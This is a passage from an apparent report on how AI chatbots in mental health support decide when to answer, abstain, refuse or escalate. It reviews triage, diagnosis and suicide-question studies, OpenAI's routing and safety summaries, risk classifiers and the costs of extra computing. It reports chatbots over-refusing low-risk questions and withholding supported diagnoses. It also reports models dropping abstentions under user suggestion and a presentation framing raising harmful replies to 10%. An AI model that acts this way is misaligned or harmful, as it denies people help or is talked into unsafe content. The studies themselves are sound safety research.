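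The procedure can also mislead when it only just succeeds. With the model Vicuna-13B and a 5% limit, it found no cut-off in 86 of 100 random splits of the data. In the other 14, the error rate on new questions averaged 5.5%, slightly above the limit, probably because the calibration sets happened to contain unusually few errors. A deployer who keeps collecting new calibration sets until one passes will run into the same problem.

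Even a valid guarantee limits only the average error rate across accepted answers. With a 5% limit, some accepted answers can still have a far higher chance of error, and in a mental health app those may be the answers to people in danger.

### Why the guarantee fails for new users

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and future cases to be exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same mix of people and messages. Suppose a system's accepted answers are wrong 2% of the time for everyday worries and 20% of the time for people in crisis. If 10% of the calibration cases involve a crisis, the average error rate is 3.8%, which is within a 5% limit. If 30% of the real users are in crisis, the same model with the same cut-off has an error rate of 7.4%, and the guarantee no longer holds. In the experiment by Salem and colleagues, a moderate change in the mix of questions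 also pushed some groups over the limit.

Such a change is likely in practice. People in severe distress use chatbots for support more than others do, so a calibration set of exam questions or messages from healthy volunteers would contain too few messages like theirs. The mix of users also changes when an app reaches a new country or age group. The guarantee also requires the model to stay the same, but companies update their models every few months.

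Real users also write in ways that researchers do not anticipate. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, an app built for mental health support by Slingshot AI, where most of the researchers work. One user had made up a code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts and for how close they were to acting on them. When the user later wrote only in code, Ash's risk classifier, a program separate from the chatbot, did not detect the risk. Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations in which the classifier had missed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them, so the two layers together missed far fewer cases than the classifier alone.

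A deployer can restore the guarantee by recalibrating on its own conversations, but this takes a lot of expert time. Clinicians who reviewed a random 600 of the Ash conversations found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in only six. At that rate, a deployer who needed 299 such conversations would have to review about 30,000. A language model that screened the conversations caught all six, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from 54% to 100%.

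### How urgent is the case?

A model's ability to tell when it might be wrong matters most in emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), a study by the lead researcher of SIM-VAIL, tested how well chatbots judge urgency. Two psychiatrists chose 28 kinds of case, such as depression with a risk of self-neglect. GPT-5.4 wrote four versions of each, one for each level of urgency: routine care, an assessment within a week, an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate help. One of the psychiatrists then checked all 112 cases. Another model turned each case into a message of about 560 words that contained every relevant fact. For each message, the 15 chatbots each chose one of the four levels and rated their confidence.

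The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In all 23, they recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Their responses often acknowledged that the person was deteriorating badly, but treated the absence of suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait.

But in 763 of their 786 wrong judgements (97.1%), the chatbots rated the case as too urgent. They did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, where they were right only 19.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Four of them got none of these cases right. Nearly 95% of all errors were off by only one level, so the chatbots typically advised people to seek an appointment sooner than necessary.

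The chatbots' confidence ratings were almost useless for deciding when to withhold an answer. Confidence was rated high in 95.6% of cases, including all 23 missed emergencies, so withholding every judgement with lower confidence would not have caught any of those emergencies. The published totals also imply that at least 700 of the 786 wrong judgements came with high confidence. Repeating the question would probably have helped little, because the chatbots gave nearly the same level each time the researchers sent the same message. However, the researchers used a setting that keeps replies stable, so more varied replies might have revealed some uncertainty.

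In the same study, all the chatbots ranked the cases in roughly the same order of urgency and differed mainly in where they set the boundaries between urgency levels. The researchers worked out a relabelling rule for each chatbot from one set of messages and applied it to new messages about the same cases. Accuracy rose, and the chatbots still recognised as many emergencies. A deployer may therefore be able to correct much of the bias without a better model, although nobody has tested these rules on new cases.

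The bias towards urgency may be justified. If missing an emergency is much worse than an unnecessary appointment, the rule from the 1950s also favours urgency, and the chatbots that over-triaged more did tend to miss fewer emergencies. But emergencies made up a quarter of this test and are surely much rarer among real users, so a chatbot with this strong a bias would unnecessarily send many people to services that are already short of staff.

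Newer models were not reliably better at recognising emergencies. In four model families, the share of emergencies that the newer model recognised ranged from 3.6 percentage points lower than the older model's to 7.1 points higher. Results also vary between tests. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite an evaluation of ChatGPT Health on 60 general medical cases, in which it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies.

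### Noticing that information is missing

Few people in distress write 560 words that contain every relevant fact, so a model also has to detect when facts are missing. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with Safe-Psych, a benchmark of 1,048 anonymised notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania, translated into English. Each note has up to five parts, starting with the patient's symptoms on arrival and continuing through psychiatric history and examinations. Two psychiatrists read every note and decided whether it contained enough information for a diagnosis and, if so, after which part there was enough. A third settled disagreements.

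In one test, nine models received the whole note and an instruction to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient. Most still diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that the psychiatrists had judged insufficient, and Gemma-3-27B diagnosed over 90%. Mistral-3.1-24B diagnosed fewer of these cases, but it also abstained on nearly 60% of the cases that did contain enough information. In general, models that abstained more often when information was insufficient also abstained more often when it was sufficient.

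A model has far more chances to withhold a supported diagnosis than to make an unsupported one, because only about 9% of the notes were insufficient. Of 1,000 notes, roughly 90 would be insufficient, and a model that diagnosed 60% of those would make 54 unsupported diagnoses. A model that abstained on 60% of the other 910 would withhold 546 supported diagnoses. Even if abstaining this often prevented all 54 unsupported diagnoses, it would be worthwhile only if each was more than ten times as bad as a withheld one. Withholding a diagnosis does little harm when a doctor can read on, but it may do much more when the user is alone at night.

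In another test, the models saw the notes one part at a time and could diagnose, ask for more information or abstain. Without an instruction to be careful, the models made the vast majority of their diagnoses before the psychiatrists thought there was enough evidence, and these early diagnoses were less accurate. After reading only the first part, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral asked for more information in over half of the cases where they should have. GPT-5.4 did so in about a quarter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than a tenth. Telling the models to ask or abstain when unsure reduced premature diagnoses but left many cases without any diagnosis. The instruction made the models more cautious overall, but not much better at telling which cases required caution.

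More capable models made more accurate diagnoses but still failed to detect missing information, and two models with specialist medical training did no better. However, the figures for cases with insufficient information rest on fewer than 100 notes from one hospital. A model that failed to abstain may also have detected its own uncertainty but not followed the instruction to abstain. Hospital notes are also very different from what a person types into a chatbot, which usually contains even less information.

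A model can also abandon an abstention during a conversation. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) removed the right option from multiple-choice medical questions, so the model should have abstained by choosing "none of the above". They then suggested the wrong options one at a time. On difficult cases from medical journals, some of them psychiatric, GPT-5.2 abstained throughout the conversation 29.5 percentage points less often than it abstained when shown all the options at once. When it had a correct answer to keep, the drop was only 2.3 points.

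Across 17 models, those that gave up an abstention when offered a suggestion often switched to a wrong answer about as frequently as to a right one, at rates of up to 50%. If someone asks why they have felt numb since spring, a chatbot may properly reply that it cannot tell. But if the person then asks whether it could be bipolar disorder, and later whether it could be their thyroid, the chatbot may settle on one of these without any new evidence.

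### Which questions to refuse

To refuse when it should, the system has to judge whether a correct answer could do harm. The RAND study of 30 questions about suicide, led by Ryan McBain, tested how closely chatbots match clinicians on this judgment. *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) describes the method. Thirteen psychiatrists and psychologists rated each question, from very low to very high, for the risk that someone could use a direct answer to harm themselves. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times and recorded how often each chatbot gave specific information.

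Except for Gemini, which answered only a quarter of the very-low-risk questions, the chatbots matched the clinicians at both extremes of risk but not in between. According to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025), ChatGPT answered 78% of high-risk questions but only 73% of low-risk ones. It often answered questions about which methods are most lethal, yet frequently refused to suggest online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness at intermediate risk in other studies.

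Those models date from 2024, and two teams have since put the same questions to newer ones. Stamatis and colleagues compared Ash with six general-purpose models. The table gives the percentage of direct answers at each level of risk.

| Clinicians' rating | GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 | Ash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very low | 100 | 53 | 63 | 5 |
| Low | 89–93 | 65 | 69 | 27 |
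| Medium | 62–69 | 13 | 19 | 18 |
| High | 34–79 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Very high | 0–14 | 0 | 0 | under 1 |

The newer models follow the clinicians' ratings more closely than the older ones, apart from GPT-5.1, which answered 79% of high-risk questions. Stamatis and colleagues emphasise that Ash gave the fewest direct answers. But Ash answered only one in twenty of the questions the clinicians considered safest, so it is heavily over-cautious by their standard.

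Ash, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 all answered very-low-risk questions less often than low-risk ones. The very-low-risk questions ask about suicide statistics, while at least one low-risk question does not mention suicide. These models may be reacting partly to the word "suicide", which is a poor indicator of a question's risk.

In March 2026 a RAND team tested the consumer apps and developer versions of five models. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the apps directly answered 4.6% of very-high-risk questions and 48.4% of high-risk questions, while the developer versions directly answered 24.8% and 80.1%. The developer versions had no added instructions, so a third-party product with its own safety instructions would probably fall in between. But a company that builds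 a wellness coach on another company's model cannot assume that its product has the same safeguards as the model maker's app.

The two follow-ups got very different results for the developer version of Gemini 3 Flash on the same 30 questions. Cantor and colleagues found that it gave direct answers 71% of the time, while Stamatis and colleagues found 22%. The two teams may have used different instructions or different versions of the model, or defined a "direct" answer differently. Cantor and colleagues count a reply as direct if it gives a person with suicidal thoughts a crisis number and urges them to call. A high rate of direct answers is therefore not bad in itself, and the overall rate is of little use for judging whether a model refuses the right questions.

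### What counts as wrong

Every signal and guarantee discussed so far depends on someone having marked past answers as right or wrong. This is easy for trivia, but in mental health the labels are uncertain because clinicians often disagree, as they did over the replies in SIM-VAIL.

Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 50 clinicians to rate the urgency of their 112 cases, and each case received five to eight ratings. Two clinicians who rated the same case chose the same level 63.1% of the time. If the ratings for a typical case split between two levels, a chatbot that always picked the more popular level would agree with any one clinician only about three-quarters of the time. At least 75% of the clinicians rating a case agreed on a single level in only 62 cases. However good a system was, it would have to abstain on many of the other 50 if it had to match an individual clinician 95% of the time.

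Agreement was better on other questions. The psychiatrists who labelled Safe-Psych agreed in 90.4% of cases on whether a note was sufficient for a diagnosis. Much of that agreement arose because most notes were sufficient, and the kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was a moderate 0.59. When both psychiatrists thought a diagnosis was possible, they chose the same one 79.9% of the time and the same broad group of disorders 89.5% of the time. The models were less accurate on the notes the psychiatrists disagreed about, so some of the models' errors probably reflect hard cases more than bad judgement.

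Disagreement among clinicians does not explain all of the chatbots' errors. Among the cases in the triage study on which clinicians clearly agreed, the chatbots were still worst at judging those that needed an assessment within a week. When at least 75% of clinicians called a case an emergency, the chatbots under-triaged it 8.1% of the time, slightly more often than in the main result.

Judging a reply by later events instead of clinicians' opinions is unreliable, because a person may recover after bad advice or die after good advice. Suicide is also very hard to predict. Elbarbary and colleagues cite research which found that traditional methods relying only on risk factors do little better than chance. A system trained on answers labelled by their outcomes would learn slowly and from very noisy data.

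A value of p = 30% can therefore mean two things. The system may lack a fact, such as whether the person has stopped taking a medicine, and there is a 30% chance that this fact would make its answer wrong. In that case, it can ask the user. Or the system may have all the facts, and three in ten clinicians would still object to its reply. Asking the user will not settle that disagreement, and abstaining may not be any safer, because some clinicians would object to that too.

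Deployers can reduce the problem by estimating the chance of specific serious faults instead of the chance that a reply is "wrong" in general. Clinicians agreed more often on emergencies and routine cases than on those in between, so labels for a missed emergency are likely to be more reliable than labels for a slightly clumsy reply. A system calibrated on serious faults could abstain or get help when one is likely, and otherwise answer in any way a reasonable clinician might. It would still need a signal that responds to those faults, and stated confidence did not respond to them in the triage study.

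## What extra computing buys

In the triage study, the chatbots' confidence ratings were high for every emergency they missed. A deployer who wants a better warning of such mistakes, or a better reply to begin with, can use more computing on each message. Each extra check costs c.

### Ways to spend more on a reply

The simplest way to use extra computing is to let the model reason for longer. A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before its reply, and a deployer can cap their length with a "thinking budget", counted in tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). With more steps, the model might connect a user's request for help with a will to their earlier remark about being a burden. It can also use the steps to justify a bad reply, as one Qwen model did in DelusionEval.

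Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question several times and using the most common answer. Suppose a yes-or-no judgement is wrong 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time, and a majority of five is wrong 5.8% of the time. But if the model gives the same wrong answer almost every time, as the chatbots in the triage study tended to, five answers are little better than one.

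A second model can check a draft reply before the user sees it, then approve, rewrite or block it. This works best when the two models make different mistakes. In SIM-VAIL, however, the Claude and GPT judges agreed with each other much more closely than the test's scores agreed with clinicians, so models from different companies may share many mistakes.

A risk detector reads the user's messages instead of the chatbot's replies. It is usually a small model, so the deployer can afford to run it on every message. It does not improve any reply, but it can trigger a banner, a direct question or a switch to a more expensive model.

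Engineers call that last option routing. The illustrative detector from earlier flags 1.13% of users. If the expensive model costs ten times as much to run as the cheaper one, and flagged users write as much as everyone else, sending only those users to it raises the total bill by about 10%. Using the expensive model for everyone would raise the bill by 900%. But the tenth of at-risk users the detector misses would stay with the cheaper model.

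### OpenAI's router

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, announced that ChatGPT would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI's tests had shown that reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. Adam Raine's parents had sued the company a week earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a router that switched models temporarily, one message at a time.

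OpenAI largely reversed this decision within weeks. Its *Model Release Notes* for 3 October describe an update to GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, to help it recognise distress better. OpenAI judged that the updated model performed "just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" on such conversations. ChatGPT would now route people in distress to GPT-5 Instant if they were using the automatic setting or a non-reasoning model, so that they got a reply sooner. The routing still affected people who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model that remained in ChatGPT until February 2026.

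The training made a large difference on OpenAI's own tests. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives scores from before and after the update, where higher is better. The mental health score, which covers conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, rose from 0.273 to 0.926. The score for emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976, and the score for users who express an intent to harm themselves rose from 0.874 to 0.933. The test conversations are hard, so these scores do not describe typical use.

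If OpenAI is right that the two models then performed equally well, better training had made longer reasoning unnecessary for these conversations. A company pays for training once but for reasoning on every message, so training is a much cheaper way to improve replies to a billion people. But OpenAI has a financial interest in this conclusion because the fast model costs less to run, and the two models could still differ on conversations that OpenAI's tests don't cover.

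OpenAI's release notes record no return to reasoning models for distressed users between October 2025 and late May 2026. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a different kind of computing that OpenAI added instead, a separate model trained for safety reasoning that writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT uses these "safety summaries" only in rare, high-risk cases, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. They address a weakness of routing each message on its own, since a request can look harmless until it is read alongside what the person wrote last week.

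OpenAI reports that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% on tests of suicide and self-harm that spanned several conversations. It does not give the starting rate, so the rate could have risen from 30% to 42% or from 70% to 97%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. A false note about past suicidal thoughts could make later replies needlessly cautious. But in ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

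ChatGPT moved to GPT-6 in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for that month, most paying users get GPT-6 Sol, while people on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan get GPT-6 Luna. The notes do not mention distress, but if Luna handles it worse than Sol, people who cannot afford a therapist will tend to get the weaker model.

### Three calls in place of one

In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) tested Chain-of-Self-Questioning, a method that uses more computing per answer and works with any model, including a rented one. It replaces one call to the model with three. In the first call, the model lists the facts it would need to answer the question. In the second, it rates its confidence in each fact from 0 to 1. If the average confidence is at least 0.90, a third call produces an answer from the facts that passed. Otherwise the system abstains.

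Şenol tested self-questioning on 11 models with 817 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, many of which target common misconceptions. With a single direct call, the models answered 12.8% of the questions wrongly. With self-questioning, they answered 8.9% wrongly and abstained on 12.3%, or about 100 questions per model. When the same models reasoned step by step without the option to abstain, they had answered 31% of those 100 questions wrongly and 69% correctly.

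Those figures are enough to work out when the method pays. About 100 abstentions avoid 31 errors, and the two extra calls per question add up to 1,634 calls. If c is the price of one call, self-questioning is better than answering everything when

31H > 100A + 1,634c,

or, dividing by 31, when

H > 3.2A + 53c.

The harm from a wrong answer must therefore be a little over three times the harm from an abstention, plus the cost of roughly 50 extra calls. The true number of calls is slightly lower, because an abstention doesn't need the third call. At one cent per call, 50 calls cost 50 cents. An error in mental health support can easily do far more harm than that, so the ratio of H to A matters much more than the cost of computing.

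Self-questioning also stops being worthwhile when a wrong answer is much worse than an abstention, because it still lets too many errors through. It leaves about 73 wrong answers and 100 abstentions, whereas a system that never answers has 817 abstentions. Ignoring the price of the calls, self-questioning is better than silence only when 73H + 100A < 817A, or when H is less than about ten times A. In the earlier example with H = 100 and A = 20, the ratio is 5 and the method helps. If A is 1 instead, the ratio is 100 and the system should not answer these questions at all.

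Random abstentions would have avoided about 13 errors per 100, so the extra calls more than doubled the number of errors avoided per abstention. But most of the wrong answers still got through. Şenol also tried lower cut-offs, and those between 0.50 and 0.80 all gave almost the same result because the models' ratings bunched near the top of the scale.

The break-even ratio depends on the questions. Şenol ran a second test with five models on 300 ordinary factual questions without answer options. Direct calls were wrong 40.3% of the time, and self-questioning cut this to 27.4% while abstaining on 17.0%. On these questions, self-questioning is worth using when H is more than about 1.3A plus the price of 16 calls. A deployer who applied the figure of 3.2 to a different set of questions could be badly wrong.

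The main test's results should be read with caution. Mistral 7B, a small model, got 89.1% of the questions right with a direct call, while GPT-5.5 got 89.0% and Claude 5 Sonnet 89.2%. These models probably don't know equally much. Some of the remaining answers marked wrong may come from faults in the questions or the answer key, which self-questioning would not catch.

Self-questioning could work better or worse in counselling than in this test. The user can often supply the missing fact, which would make self-questioning more useful. But a chatbot that endorses a delusion or repeatedly reassures someone with OCD may have high confidence in every fact it lists, so self-questioning might not catch the mistake. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test developed with more than 80 licensed experts that covers difficult relationships and everyday stress as well as emergencies.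 Trying self-questioning on conversations like these would be more informative than trying it on more trivia questions.

### Twenty-two calls

A more expensive design comes from Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*. It combines an instruction to abstain when evidence is lacking with an automatic gate, and it withholds the answer if either one signals a problem. The gate uses three scores between 0 and 1. Agreement is the share of three repeated answers that match, stability is how little the answer changes when the system rewords the question, and coverage is how much of the answer appears in the documents supplied. The gate blocks an answer when

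1 − (agreement + stability + coverage) / 3 > 0.55.

Hintsanen estimates about 22 calls per question, although the calls listed in the paper add up to only seven. Hintsanen considers the extra computing justified in high-stakes fields such as medicine and law, but not in casual conversation. That distinction is hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because a chat about a bad day at work can turn into a disclosure of suicidal thoughts.

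The results give little reason to use the extra computing, even where the stakes are high. In a test of 50 questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini handled 98% correctly with the instruction alone, which takes one call. The full design's 21 additional calls did not improve that result. With the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, the full design reduced unsupported answers from 6% to 4%, a difference of one question.

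The gate was more useful in a second test, where the models received 100 questions with no documents and should have abstained on all of them. GPT-3.5-turbo followed the instruction to abstain on only 62, and the gate raised this to 100. All three models are old, and Hintsanen describes the design as a research demonstration that isn't ready for production.

In the same test, the gate alone blocked 98% to 100% of answers when no documents were supplied. The test counted each blocked answer as a success, but a counselling app with this gate would probably refuse to answer almost everything. Someone describing a panic attack seldom supplies documents, so coverage would be zero, and the answer would pass only if agreement and stability added up to at least 1.35 out of 2.

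### More reasoning does not mean better abstention

Presacan and colleagues tested longer reasoning on psychiatric cases. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the Safe-Psych notes one part at a time, told it to diagnose only when the evidence was sufficient, and varied its thinking budget.

| Thinking budget | Under-abstention (diagnosed despite insufficient information) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 24.2% |
| 128 tokens | 18.9% |
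| 2,048 tokens | 23.2% |

The apparent gain from the short reasoning budget, and its reversal with the long one, could easily be chance. Only about 95 notes had insufficient information, so these rates correspond to roughly 23, 18 and 22 notes. The clearer result is that over-abstention was high at every budget. With 2,048 tokens it was 71.4%, so the model withheld most of the diagnoses that the evidence supported. Larger budgets made its diagnoses more accurate but did not improve its decisions about when to give one.

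This agrees with AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests with unanswerable and underspecified questions. As Presacan and colleagues summarise it, training models to reason reduced their abstention by 24% on average, and larger reasoning budgets reduced it further. The models in that study are now out of date, but longer reasoning had a similar effect in the UtilityBench tests of 2026. One plausible cause is that developers train reasoning models on problems that have an answer and reward them for reaching it.

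OpenAI's reasons for routing distressed users to reasoning models concern the skill of applying safety rules, which is different from noticing missing information. OpenAI trains those models to reason about its safety guidelines before they reply. A model can work out whether a request breaks a written rule by rereading the rule and the conversation. Noticing that a fact is missing is harder, because nothing in the conversation points to it. Longer reasoning therefore helps more with refusals than with abstentions.

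### Layered safeguards in real conversations

In Slingshot AI's app Ash, the chatbot responds to signs of danger, and a separate risk classifier reads only the user's messages. The classifier's fast model flags anything that might concern suicide or self-harm, then its slower language model filters out false alarms. If the slower model confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources, and the company's software monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

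Stamatis and colleagues audited this system on 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December. A language model read each conversation four times and flagged 800 as possible cases. The classifier had already caught 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the rest and confirmed the 80 missed cases mentioned earlier. In three of those 80, the chatbot also failed to offer crisis resources.

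Stamatis and colleagues report those three failures as 0.015% of all conversations, or 0.38% of the flagged ones. The share of at-risk people who were missed is more useful. If all 456 cases the classifier caught were real, it missed 15% of the real cases among the flagged conversations, and the two layers together missed 0.6%. If some of the 456 were false alarms, both rates are higher.

All three failures involved self-harm, not suicide. In one, the user's last message contained only an abbreviation that could have meant self-harm. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact a human but gave no number. In the third, Ash helped the user through an urge to self-harm without mentioning a crisis line, and the user wrote afterwards that the urge had passed. The audit counts this third case as an error, though it may have been one of the more helpful conversations in the sample. A poor reply,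 meanwhile, counts as a success if it includes a hotline number.

The error rates are lower bounds, because nobody checked the conversations that the language model did not flag. Clinicians reviewed a September conversation if any of the four readings flagged it, but a December conversation only if at least three did. All three failures came from September, and the stricter threshold may partly explain why none were found in December. The audit also did not measure false alarms. Four of its six authors work for Slingshot, which has a commercial interest in the outcome.

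A deployer would pay for a separate classifier to catch danger that the chatbot misses, but the audit doesn't count those cases. It shows how often the chatbot caught what the classifier missed. Other results from Stamatis and colleagues suggest that the classifier could catch some of the chatbot's failures. When they tested the chatbot on prompts about suicide and self-harm, 0.4% of its replies were harmful. The rate rose to 10% when they added that the request was for a presentation. A classifier that reads the user's earlier messages might notice danger that the chatbot misses because of this excuse, but the researchers didn't include the classifier in this test.

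### The cost of waiting

The delay from extra computing depends on how the system runs it. The three calls in self-questioning must run one after another, so if each takes four seconds, the user waits twelve. Five repeated answers can run at the same time and take about four seconds, though they cost more. OpenAI introduced o3-pro in 2025 for questions where it thought reliability was worth a wait of a few minutes. A wait that long could be very hard on someone who has just said they want to die.

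In the earlier example, with H = 100, A = 20 and a 10% chance of error, a check lowered the average loss from 10 to 5.4. If some people leave before the checked reply arrives, and each suffers the full loss of 20, the check is still worthwhile as long as fewer than about 32% of people leave. For an everyday message with a 1% chance of error, the same check would never change the decision, so any wait would add to the loss without any benefit. Delay is therefore another reason to reserve extra computing for the conversations that need it.

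Commercial pressure favours speed. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 because users preferred faster replies, and it shortened it again in February. That preference probably comes far more from people asking for recipes than from people in distress, but the default applies to both.

GPT-6 can start answering while it continues to reason. This shortens the wait, but if a check then finds a problem, the system cannot withhold what the user has already read. A safer version would immediately send a brief acknowledgement and a question, and hold back any advice until the checks are complete. The user's reply might settle whatever the system was unsure about.

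### Computing or people

Money for computing could also pay for human help. Suppose a model call costs one cent and half an hour with a trained crisis worker costs $20. Adding 21 calls to one reply for each of a million users would cost $210,000, which would pay for 10,500 half-hour conversations with crisis workers. That is almost enough for one conversation with each of the 11,335 people the illustrative detector flagged. If a deployer would otherwise spend heavily on checking everyone's messages, spending the money on human help would very likely do more good.

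But human help is much harder to buy quickly. Stamatis and colleagues cite figures showing that 137 million Americans live in areas short of mental health professionals, that filling the gap would take about 6,800 more practitioners, and that the median wait for a psychiatrist is 43 to 67 days. Companies also assign few people to this work. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. A company that saves on computing will not necessarily spend the savings on crisis workers.

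Extra computing can help direct human help to the people more likely to need it. Offering a conversation to all 11,335 flagged people would cost about $227,000, although most of them would not be at risk. The optimistic second check described earlier would narrow the group to about 1,315, reducing the cost of human conversations to about $26,000. The check itself would cost less than $2,400, even at 21 model calls per person. But it would wrongly rule out some people at risk, who would still need a good answer from the chatbot.

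## What can take the place of an answer

The earlier examples set the harm of a wrong answer at H = 100 and the harm of an abstention at A = 20, so a system should answer when the chance of error is at most 20%. A depends on what the person gets instead of an answer, even if that is only a stock phrase. If a better substitute halves A to 10, the threshold falls to 10% and the system should withhold more answers. A deployer who wants a more cautious system therefore has to improve what it offers in place of an answer. A helpline number that doesn't work in the user's country hardly lowers A.

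### Asking a question first

A clarifying question is useful when the user knows a fact that would change the reply. If someone asks whether their numbness is a side effect, knowing when they started the medicine may remove most of the uncertainty.

Suppose a draft has a 30% chance of being wrong because such a fact is missing. Answering has an expected loss of 30, and abstaining has a loss of 20. Asking one question would cut the chance of error to 5%, but the effort and delay add a loss of 2, and one person in ten leaves without replying, which loses as much as abstaining. The expected loss from asking is then 2 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.5, much lower than for either alternative. A second question that cuts the chance of error from 5% to 4% would have an expected loss of 7.6, compared with 5 for answering straight away. With these numbers, the system should ask once and then answer.

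Models can learn to ask better questions. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a small model on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. The model earned 0.3 points for replying "I don't know" to an unanswerable question and another 0.7 if it correctly named the missing information. It lost a point for replying "I don't know" to an answerable question. Training made the model much better at handling unanswerable questions, and about as good as the far larger DeepSeek-R1. But the researchers knew what was missing from each unanswerable question. A message from someone in distress may leave out several things, and the user may be hiding the most important one.

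In a possible crisis, the most useful question is usually whether the person is thinking about suicide, because much else depends on the answer. Screening can be short. The ASQ, a tool from the US National Institute of Mental Health, has four yes-or-no questions. When Horowitz and colleagues developed it in children's emergency departments in 2012, it identified 97% of the young patients who were at risk according to a longer questionnaire, and wrongly flagged about 12% of the others.

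Those patients were in a hospital, where staff could act on a "yes", but a chatbot often can't. In the tests behind Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment of OpenAI's new mode for teenagers, a tester playing a teenager in crisis asked why ChatGPT was asking about a plan when it couldn't stop them anyway. The objection is fair, because clinicians ask about plans to judge the urgency and help the person stay away from anything dangerous, while a chatbot that does nothing with the answer is only collecting details. If someone writes that they have already hurt themselves, or are about to, the chatbot should give the emergency number before asking any questions.

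Some questions also fail to settle whether an answer would be safe. According to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), ChatGPT refused to give a teenager weight-loss instructions without first knowing the teenager's weight. That is better than handing over a diet. But a teenager with an eating disorder has a reason to lie, and even a truthful answer can mislead. One of Common Sense Media's test characters, for example, is a 16-year-old with a normal weight and a severe eating disorder.

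### Answering the safe part

OpenAI trained its older models to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. This works badly when the same words could come from a nurse, a novelist or a person in danger, because the model can't tell who is writing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes the training method that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. The method, called "safe completions", grades the reply for safety, whatever the user's intent.

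In simplified form, a reply's score is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a parent asks which things at home could be dangerous to a suicidal teenager. The scores below are invented.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A detailed ranking of dangers | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General advice on making the home safer and on asking the teenager directly about suicide | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

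Multiplying the two scores means that extra helpfulness can't make up for a dangerous reply, and that a bare refusal scores very low. A reply that declines and then offers a useful alternative can still score well.

OpenAI tested safe-completion training by comparing GPT-5 with o3, which was trained the older way, and by running a controlled experiment. The training made models safer on ambiguous requests and more helpful overall, and their remaining mistakes were less severe. These are the company's own results. Much of the work concerned fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where leaving out the technical detail removes most of the danger. In mental health, the danger may lie in the tone or in agreeing with the user, so there is often no specific passage to remove.

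Later tests suggest that the method has not resolved what to leave out. The GPT-5 models that Stamatis and colleagues tested still differed widely in how often they directly answered high-risk questions. Transluce's examples of replies that both help and harm are also partial answers, but they include material that should have been left out.

### Spotting distress and giving a referral

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published by TIME in October, reported on research which found that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to resources. The research appears to be a Scale AI study released that month with the same finding. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. For each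 conversation, they also revised a language model's draft list of things a good reply should do. Three language models then judged whether each reply did them.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give usable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
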